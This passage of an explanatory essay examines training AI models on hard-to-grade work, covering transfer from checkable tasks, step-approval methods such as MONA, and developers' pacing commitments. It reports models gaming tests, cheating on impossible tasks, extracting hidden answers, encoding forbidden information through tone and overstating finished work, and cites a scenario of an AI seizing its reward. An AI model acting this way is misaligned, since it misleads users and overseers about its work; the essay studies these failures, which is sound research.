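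OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the new signal. It does show that testing a model with the same kind of judgement used to train it can hide the error. The quick withdrawal also suggests a limit to the damage, since people notice flattery when they see enough of it.

### What one heavy user saw

The models that people use for difficult work in 2026 may have learned similar habits. In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research on how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversell their work, Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often left out substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. It usually skipped the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and a program couldn't easily check the result. Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded the model for leaving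 out parts that might visibly fail and not reporting the omission.

In another case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code.

The models hardly seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't help much with grading. Greenblatt expects the causes to be partly separate from those of the overselling, but doesn't name them. Developers may do little RL on such tasks, and if so, some of the poor work would come from too little training rather than from inaccurate scores.

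He also used separate copies of the models as reviewers. They helped, but their ratings sometimes poorly reflected real progress, because attempts that cheated looked better despite achieving less. Training on such ratings would reinforce the cheating.

Greenblatt is one user with an unusual way of working, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is less competent when the task is vague or hard to check.

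### Other explanations

Limited ability could produce much of the same behaviour. A model may skip the hardest part of a project because it can't do that part, and may report success because it can't tell that it failed. Greenblatt says that he often couldn't separate these two explanations. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all the instructions, it immediately answered no, which suggests that it could have reported the omission without being asked. But the question was also a hint that something was missing, which makes the omission easier to notice.

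The length of the work is another possible reason that models stop early. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often declared a task finished just before filling it. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop later, at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suggests that the models may have learned to finish early because running out of space in training meant failing the task. The models would still have learned this habit from rewards, but because of the limits of the training set-up rather than because a grader misjudged the work.

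The experiment at Scale AI avoids these problems because its models differed only in the judge that trained them. But it used much smaller models and single answers. Nobody outside the developers can run the same comparison on a model like Opus.

### Measuring the problem from inside and outside

Developers' own reports are more favourable than Greenblatt's experience. In documentation that he quotes, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, "on essentially every dimension we can measure". But on tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, the model reward hacked about 20% of the time, even with clear instructions not to. Greenblatt notes that earlier models did so at a similar rate. Impossible tasks are a good test of cheating because any attempt that passes must have cheated.

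Greenblatt says a developer's measurements might look better than his experience because his tasks are atypical, the developer tunes its models against its own measures, and it has a commercial reason to describe its product favourably. His own impressions may also be unreliable, since he remembers the failures that wasted his time and has no count of the tasks that went well.

Outside testers also have trouble evaluating models, even on tasks that a program can score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

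| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6's result is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6's under the usual rule, which counts cheats as failures. Counting them as successes makes the estimate at least 24 times as long, and leaving them out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't purely a result of training.

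The model's training may have rewarded this kind of behaviour, but METR's test can't show that. Based on METR's results, a buyer who looked only at whether the tests passed would have greatly overestimated the model.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly open and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of misbehaviour inside the company, which OpenAI shared with METR. OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, which would put pressure on the model to hide what it was doing. METR would be more worried by a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because it might only be better at avoiding detection. METR says that outsiders can't rule this out before a release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

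## Does training on checkable tasks improve the rest?

A developer could avoid misleading scores by using RL only on checkable tasks. The loss from doing so would depend on transfer, for example on how much practice on code improves a model's legal memos.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers began with a narrower problem, which is whether a model that has seen only easy examples of a task can do the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open model. In one test they showed it ten high-school science and mathematics questions with answers, and then asked it college questions. They compared the result with the model's score after college examples and its score after no examples at all:

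share recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

Suppose a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples then recover 80% of the gain from hard ones. Across six ways of defining difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain. The share fell when the examples were much easier than the questions. For college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

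Training on easy data sometimes worked better than training on hard data. It usually did when hard examples cost twice as much to collect, and also when 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This supports a cautious developer's use of easy data, since the choice is often between accurate scores on easy work and flawed scores on hard work.

Hase and colleagues think the ten examples drew out knowledge the model had already picked up in pretraining, rather than teaching it new skills. The model may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining. The tests needed questions with known answers, so they can't show what happens on problems that people can't label reliably with any amount of effort.

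Later work is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on human measures of difficulty. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. Models trained on one level did best on neighbouring levels and worse on more distant ones, sometimes worse than with no training. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the human measures, so some of the "hard" questions in older studies may not have been especially hard for a model. Still, Hase and colleagues had checked that their model's accuracy fell as questions got harder by the human measures.

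### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied what happens when a model learns from a less capable one. The team trained GPT-4 on answers labeled by a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, including that model's mistakes. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the team also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions.

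These percentages use a different baseline from Hase and colleagues' figures. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the untrained student 75, the student after learning from the teacher 75, and the student trained on correct labels 80. Measured from the teacher's score, the student has recovered 75% of the gap, even though training added nothing to the untrained student's score. A developer deciding whether to train needs to know the gain over the untrained student.

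The method did particularly badly at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to grading open-ended work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* later returned to this problem. Two people spent a week on it with small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on it for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But the agents could keep testing their ideas against a score, which a developer training on market plans can't do. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results also vanished in production.

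Other tests suggest why such gains can be fragile. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods on less tidy data, where a feature other than truth was conspicuous or the model couldn't know the answers to some questions. The methods often relied on the wrong feature and were overconfident on questions about values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an example of knowledge that can't be elicited because the model doesn't have it. A model judging poems can't discover that a reader likes only those that mention the sun unless it is told. A client's unstated preferences about risk pose the same problem for a model writing a strategy.

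### From mathematics to law and medicine

In all of these experiments, the training and the test involved the same kind of task. Moving from mathematics to legal advice changes the kind of task as well as the difficulty. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for transfer between kinds of task, using 16 tests with answer keys to compare 18 openly available models before and after RL. RL raised scores by an average of 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and lowered them by an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Outside the fields they had trained on, six of the 18 models improved, and individual results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

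Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code. They lost 0.3 points on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, which is effectively no change.

Published models differ in many ways besides their training tasks, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. None improved significantly outside its area, and the copies trained on mathematics and on code got worse. The gap between gains inside and outside the training area widened as training continued. With a different starting model, training on mathematics raised the score outside mathematics by 1.4 points.

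Some of the measured losses may come from scoring errors. One of the untrained models scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, where every answer is yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise most of the model's answers. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found a related problem after code training, when a model's rigid output format made it harder to extract its answers to other questions. Such faults can make a model look worse at law when only its answer formatting has got worse.

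The same study found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it improved coding performance. Transfer is more consistent between closely related tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains from 6.3% in arithmetic to 11.7% in algebra on related tasks the model hadn't practised.

How a developer trains may matter as much as what it trains on. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained copies of the same models on identical data, some with RL and some by imitation. The RL versions' gains carried over to question sets on common sense, science and health care, while the imitation versions sometimes lost general ability. A developer that uses RL only for checkable tasks and imitation for the rest may therefore lose some of the model's general ability. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*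 (2026) found that when rewards are scarce or noisy, success depends mostly on what the model learned before RL.

### From mathematics to conversation

The clearest experiment on open-ended work comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned only to predict text, using the same algorithm and 5,000 requests for each copy. One copy trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking the final answer. Another trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring its responses. They also tested a published model that had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects.

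| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, checked by program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| 230,000 checkable questions, many subjects | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| 5,000 chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved chat a great deal. On AlpacaEval it produced 45% of the gain that chat training did, and on Arena-Hard 71%, calculated with the formula from the easy-to-hard experiments. For a model twice the size, the shares were 43% and 59%. But training on checkable questions seems to have reached a limit, because using 46 times as many barely improved chat further. Training on only 1,000 chat requests raised the AlpacaEval score to 34.8, slightly above the score from the 230,000 checkable questions.

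Training on chat transferred almost fully to checkable tasks. The chat copy was trained without reference answers, yet it matched the mathematics copy on MATH500 and code, and fell behind only on the hardest competition problems. This complicates the argument about incentives, because a developer that trains on open-ended work with an imperfect score may also gain much of the skill at checkable tasks.

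Starting from a model that has only learned to predict text probably inflates the transfer. Such a model often doesn't answer the question at all, so any RL that teaches it to answer will help with chat. Commercial models learned to answer long ago. The models Hu and colleagues studied could already follow instructions, which may be one reason they gained so little outside the fields they were trained in. Even in Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training left the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, unchanged at 43.4%.

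Models judged the chat results, and a judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still beat mathematics training, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. Some of the remaining lead could come from more polished writing rather than better content.

Training on checkable tasks can also undo gains from chat training. When the team trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score held steady. When they reversed the order, the model kept its mathematical ability and scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard.

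*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions. The model picks the best of several answers, and a program checks its choice. Someone still has to decide which answer is best, but only once per question. Preliminary experiments showed a substantial improvement on open-ended tasks.

### Benchmarks and paid work

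One could also look for transfer by comparing the same generation of models on checkable tests and on paid work. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Around the same time, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on 47.6% of GDPval's office tasks.

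The projects require skills that a mathematics contest doesn't, such as producing a usable video file, and a model can fail a project because it lacks one skill. Scores of 100% on one test and 2.5% on another also aren't comparable measures of ability. The gap between them therefore doesn't establish that skill at mathematics and code hardly transfers.

The comparison could also mislead in the opposite direction. Developers train commercial models on open-ended work too, so a good score on an office task may come from that training rather than from transfer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this point about writing. It cites an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the view that RL on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. It replies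 that models write well because people can judge writing fairly reliably, and developers have trained on those judgments directly.

### Ability, and what a model does with it

Training on checkable tasks could affect both a model's ability to do other work, such as writing a sound legal memo, and its disposition to use that ability when nobody can check. Suppose it raises the share of memos the model is able to write well from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of cases in which it uses that ability from 90% to 60%. Clients would get good memos 36% of the time both before and after the training. A test that the model recognizes as a test mostly measures ability.

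Training on checkable tasks gives little direct reason to expect that a model will try to do the work properly when no one checks it. If a grader never makes a mistake, a model that tries to do the work properly and a model that tries only to pass the check earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only when there is no check. On an unchecked legal memo, the first still looks for the clause that defeats the client's case, while the second may stop once the memo seems finished. Restricting training to checkable tasks does remove one cause of bad habits, because a perfect grader never rewards a model for fooling it, whereas flawed graders do.

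Current models can program well and still cheat or misreport their work, even though software is where developers have done the most checkable training. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both are highly capable programmers. Impossible tasks are unusual, though, and we can't tell from these figures whether checkable training, flawed graders or something else produced the behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.5, which skipped the hard parts of research projects, but the cause is uncertain there too.

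### How much transfer, and how to find out

Transfer seems strong between checkable tasks that need similar reasoning. It is partial for short conversations, perhaps around half of what direct training would bring, though that estimate comes from experiments that used raw models and had other models judge the results. It is close to zero on tests of professional knowledge in small models that can already follow instructions. None of these experiments tested work lasting days or had professionals grade the results. Larger models might transfer more because they have more knowledge for training to draw out, but Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training field grew with model size. There is no good evidence of transfer to disposition.

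Bowkis and colleagues explain that nobody can measure transfer to a task without being able to evaluate it. As substitutes, they suggest work that only experts can judge and research finished after the model's training data ends, where the result is known but the model hasn't read it.

One experiment with four copies of a strong commercial model could test both transfer from checkable tasks and training with a flawed grader. One copy gets no further training. The other three get equal amounts of computing: one trains on checkable tasks, another on legal memos graded by non-lawyers, who stand in for a flawed grader, and the third on legal memos graded by experienced lawyers. Lawyers who don't know which copy wrote what then grade new memos from all four. Transfer is the checkable-task copy's gain over the untrained copy, as a share of the gain of the copy trained by lawyers. Comparing the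 checkable-task copy with the copy trained by non-lawyers shows whether flawed training would have done better.

To measure disposition, the researchers would tell each copy that a lawyer will check half of its memos line by line and nobody will review the other half. Any drop in quality on the supposedly unreviewed half would be a failure of disposition, provided the model believes what it is told.

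With about 200 memos for each copy and condition, the gap between 40% and 50% good memos would be twice its standard error. That makes 1,600 memos, which would take 3,200 hours to mark at two hours each and cost $320,000 at $100 an hour. The training would probably cost much more. Some of the memos should concern disputes that courts decided after the model's training data ends, because a judgment can expose mistakes that all the lawyers missed.

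## What would a developer lose by training only on checkable tasks?

Skill at code and mathematics seems to carry over only partly, at best, to legal memos and market plans, so a developer that uses RL only on checkable tasks may end up with a model that does this other work less well than if it had been trained on it directly. The developer can also lose sales if customers pay less or choose a rival, even when its model is no worse, and it can lose time if the restriction delays a release.

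The restriction applies only to training. A developer that never uses RL on market plans can still sell a model that writes them.

### The invented example again

In the earlier example, a manufacturer pays 100 for each market plan it accepts. Training with a flawed grader produced a model whose plans looked good 70% of the time and were good 45% of the time. Let t be the percentage of good plans from a model that trains only on checkable tasks, and suppose again that this model's failures are obvious. If buyers can judge the plans, restraint costs the developer, per attempt,

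45 − t

If buyers can't judge them, it costs

70 − t = (45 − t) + 25

The extra 25 is payment for plans that only look good, so losing it reduces sales but not capability. In the table, a negative cost is a gain, and the last column uses the worse case, in which the flawed grader leaves only 25% of the model's plans good.

| Good plans after checkable training (t) | Cost if buyers can judge | Cost if buyers can't judge | Cost in the worse case if buyers can judge |
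|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 40 | −5 |
| 40% | 5 | 30 | −15 |
| 45% | 0 | 25 | −20 |
| 55% | −10 | 15 | −30 |

When t is 45, a developer that trains only on checkable tasks loses nothing if buyers can judge quality. If they can't, it loses 25, and t would have to reach 70 to eliminate that loss. Better transfer alone is therefore unlikely to remove the incentive to train on flawed scores.

Suppose the model wrote good plans 20% of the time before any RL. In the experiment that compared mathematics training with chat training, mathematics training produced 45% or 71% as much gain as chat training, depending on the test. If the same shares applied here, t would be about 31 or 38, and the cost with informed buyers would be about 14 or 7. With no transfer, t would stay at 20 and the cost would be 25. These figures leave out what the developer saves on graders and computing.

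The cautious developer also loses less if buyers check every convincing plan themselves. If each check costs buyers 27, the model trained with the flawed grader is worth about 26 per attempt, and the cautious developer's model is worth 0.73t. The two are equal when t is about 36, because the cautious model's failures are obvious and waste less of the buyer's time.

Lost time is harder to express in money, but the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete gives a rough measure. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, if a developer releases a model six weeks late, the longest tasks it can complete are about a fifth shorter than those a rival's newest model can complete. After a four-month delay, they are about half as long.

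### Five ways to hold back

A developer can hold back in several ways, and each gives up something different.

| Form of restraint | What the developer does with market plans | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| RL only where an answer key exists | Uses no RL on them | Any skill that doesn't transfer |
| Imitation where grading is poor | Trains the model to copy good consultants' plans | Most improvement beyond the consultants |
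| Approval of steps | Rewards each step that an expert endorses in advance | Good strategies that experts don't recognise |
| Splitting the job | Uses RL on sales figures, costs and customs rules | Training in how the parts fit together |
| Human final judgment | Trains the model to set out options and evidence | Sales of unsupervised work |

A task with a reliable grader gives an idea of how much performance a developer can lose by relying on imitation. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a model to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer, which a program can check. The model succeeded in 76% of test runs after imitation alone and in 88% after RL with a reward for success. With further training, its success rate fell to 83% on new computers, though it still did well on the training ones. Imitation alone was therefore 7 to 12 percentage points worse. With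 a poor grader, RL would probably add less, so the developer would lose less by leaving it out.

Splitting a job into checkable parts works best when those parts contain most of the value. A program can check the import duty in a market plan, but not the decision to enter the market. In the study of GitHub developers, a large increase in code led to a much smaller increase in finished releases. Similarly, faster work on customs rules might improve the whole plan only a little.

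If people make the final judgment, the time they spend reviewing limits how much work a customer can save. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, reviewing a model's work took experts about 27% as long as doing the task, so even a model that never failed would save at most about 73% of their time. People can also approve bad work, so this approach still depends on how well they can judge it.

### Approving steps in advance

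Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of rewarding steps at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with reward hacks that take more than one step. Suppose a model first writes the criteria for judging a market plan and then writes the plan. It can get a perfect score by choosing easy criteria. Ordinary RL teaches it to do this, because training credits the first step with the rewards that follow:

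r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It credits the first step only with

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. A model can still learn long plans this way, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

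In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.09, and the program then passes half of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is 0.59 with thorough tests and 1.09 with easy tests, so ordinary RL favours easy tests. MONA counts only the 0.09 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours neither.

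The actual results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on good tests that the researchers had withheld.

In the other experiment with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and sceptically for an English one. Its score rose above the best achievable without knowing the nationality, while the model trained with MONA scored roughly at that limit.

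MONA therefore earned measurably less reward than the other model in both experiments, but the difference was reward that the other model had earned by cheating. Both experiments were small, with two steps each. In the programming experiment, the researchers also told the model to write bad code at the start, so that training had something to improve.

The loss would be more serious where a surprising strategy really is better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder until the game was over. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. DeepMind could safely train on results because Go has an exact score. In business strategy, it may be impossible to tell a brilliant surprise from a mistake that the grader likes.

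The developer also has to give up useful information about outcomes. When the researchers let a fixed copy of a model complete the loan decision and used its score as the approval, the main model learned to hide nationality again. Under MONA, a developer therefore couldn't use later sales to reward a step in a market plan, even if the sales figures were accurate.

Someone also has to judge the steps, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise in the field and careful annotation. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as people can evaluate accurately.

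The researchers who proposed MONA don't recommend it for today's systems. They think developers can still detect most reward hacking and stop it by changing the reward, but that this will become harder as models improve. A developer could also train on flawed scores and stop before the hacking outweighs the gains. In one experiment with a weak rubric judge, the model improved for 200 steps before it began to get worse. But choosing when to stop requires a better judge than the one used in training.

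### The pressure to cut corners

Cotra worried that safer methods would lose to cheaper ones even if they worked. In the appendices to her 2022 essay on Cold Takes, she considered requiring a model to justify its actions. She expected this to work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and are decisive, but not in economics or policy, where the evidence is much more open to interpretation.

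Researchers have proposed two methods for such cases, debate and amplification, which try to break a large claim into smaller ones until each is easy to check. Cotra knew of no one who had made this work for questions such as whether an action is honest and helpful. The only systematic study of debate she knew of, which used people in place of models, concluded that dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

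Even a method that worked might need more computing or data than ordinary human feedback, because learning something can be much easier than explaining it. Cotra thought this could create a lot of pressure to "cut corners" and return to plain feedback. She also suggested telling evaluators to reward honest procedures instead of good results, which is close to the idea behind MONA and has a similar drawback.

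Whether the safer method is less efficient depends on what a developer measures. Plain feedback may bring more reward per dollar but less real improvement. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, but accuracy to only 1.1 times. Rewards that checked the answer itself raised accuracy more than four times as much for each unit of extra reward.

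Restraint in training has improved models in other cases too. MONA produced better programs. In Amazon's rubric experiment, training on vague questions made a model worse, and narrower questions improved it. OpenAI would probably have done better without the flattering GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

In all of these cases except GPT-4o, the researchers compared the models on a separate test. A developer without a separate test of its market plans would see only that the safer method earned less reward. It could then choose the less safe method, sincerely believing that it was building the better product.

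### One developer or all of them

A developer that is alone in training only on checkable tasks may lose entire contracts to a rival. If every developer did the same, the loss would shrink to the real difference in quality, 45 − t per attempt.

At t = 30, that loss is 15. Customers would get fewer good plans, so a joint agreement to hold back would make them worse off too. In the worse case the loss is −5, so everyone would gain from an agreement. But if buyers can't judge the plans, each developer has a reason to break it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement is therefore most useful when flawed training damages the real work, which is also when developers relying on the flawed scores are least likely to notice they need one.

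### A promise to pause

No company has tested a promise to train only on checkable tasks, but Anthropic did promise to stop training under certain conditions. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safety measures required at each, and it included a commitment to pause development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

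Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests couldn't show whether the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company would find it very hard to meet the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the policy's argument that pausing while less careful developers go ahead "could result in a world that is less safe".

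People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge such changes on their merits, because punishing every revision makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments.

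Other parts of the policy lasted. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it calls reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. This suggests that a company can keep a promise alone, and lead others to copy it, while keeping it takes little sacrifice. A promise to train only on checkable tasks would probably last if the skills learned transferred well to tasks that are hard to check, and come under heavy pressure if they transferred poorly.

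### Calls to slow down together

During 2026, people inside the industry increasingly argued for joint restraint. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but didn't ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that such calls are for joint action because slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the developers to work together.

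That month Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, but warned that some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping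 called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic then took some small steps alone. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short.

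Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites his example of the Mythos model, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

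The newsletter's author doubts that the latest delay was real, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, so investors don't seem to have seen it as costly. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

### Limits based on checkability

None of these promises limits training according to how well a developer can grade the work, and no developer is known to have made one that does. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. The review could lead it to drop tasks with poor graders, but the article doesn't mention that as a goal. OpenAI's practice of not training on its models' written reasoning restricts what it grades, but still lets it train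 on any kind of task.

Limiting training to checkable tasks should cost a developer less than a pause, because it could keep training. But the limit would be harder to define, since tasks differ by degree in how easy they are to grade, and Anthropic found even its capability levels ambiguous. It would also be harder to verify. Outsiders can learn roughly when a company releases a model, but they would have to read its training tasks and test its graders to know whether it was keeping to the limit. Evaluators with employee-level access could do this for a sample of tasks. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR may be the first outside organisation able to try.

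## Will market pressure produce better graders?

A developer that trains only on checkable tasks gives up less as more work becomes checkable. If customers' money pays for better graders, developers may not have to choose between training on flawed scores and avoiding hard-to-check tasks. Most people who have argued about this were thinking of alignment research, because they hope AI will do much of it.

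In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects "strong economic incentives" to fix many problems with evaluating AI work, and expects some of the fixes to work for alignment research. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was at Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay and later joined Anthropic. He argues that a developer that can tell good work from bad can train on the difference, or improve its models by trial and error without training on the scores. Poor evaluation therefore slows the automation of product design, business strategy and cancer research as well as safety work. It also slows AI developers, because a company that asks a model how to build better AI will fail if the answer just reinforces its mistaken ideas.

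Carlsmith also sees limits to what market pressure can do. A company can retry a failed training run, but a mistake in its argument that a powerful AI is safe may leave no second chance. Companies may also automate AI research long before biology or physics, so better graders for science could arrive when AI is already dangerous. Or companies may never build those graders, and instead train on tasks with exact scores until general skill carries over to other tasks. Carlsmith thinks this might require much more powerful models, and the evidence on transfer so far suggests it would be a slow way to improve at tasks like writing legal memos.

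### Waiting for the work to fail

A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought it got the economics wrong. The commenter argued that few jobs need someone to judge the work when it is delivered. Bridge design is an exception because "failure is far away and catastrophic". But a company that hires a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers, and code that cheats its tests doesn't work when people use it.

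In the commenter's example, someone who can't judge business plans gives an AI $100,000 and promises a reward if the account ever yields $1 billion. The person withdraws the money, waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for fraud, and only then gives the reward. On this view, companies could automate most of the economy and make trillions of dollars without getting better at evaluation.

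Carlsmith had already objected in the essay that results like this make poor training material because they are slow and scarce. The commenter answered that people reached the moon without first practising on moon landings, so an AI that could pursue long-term goals might not need to practise on billion-dollar companies either. To check that he had understood, Carlsmith restated the view as being that nearly everything can be evaluated by waiting for it to fail, but that alignment is an exception. The commenter roughly agreed, and expected the method to bring "unprecedented profits" until the AI could seize the reward for itself.

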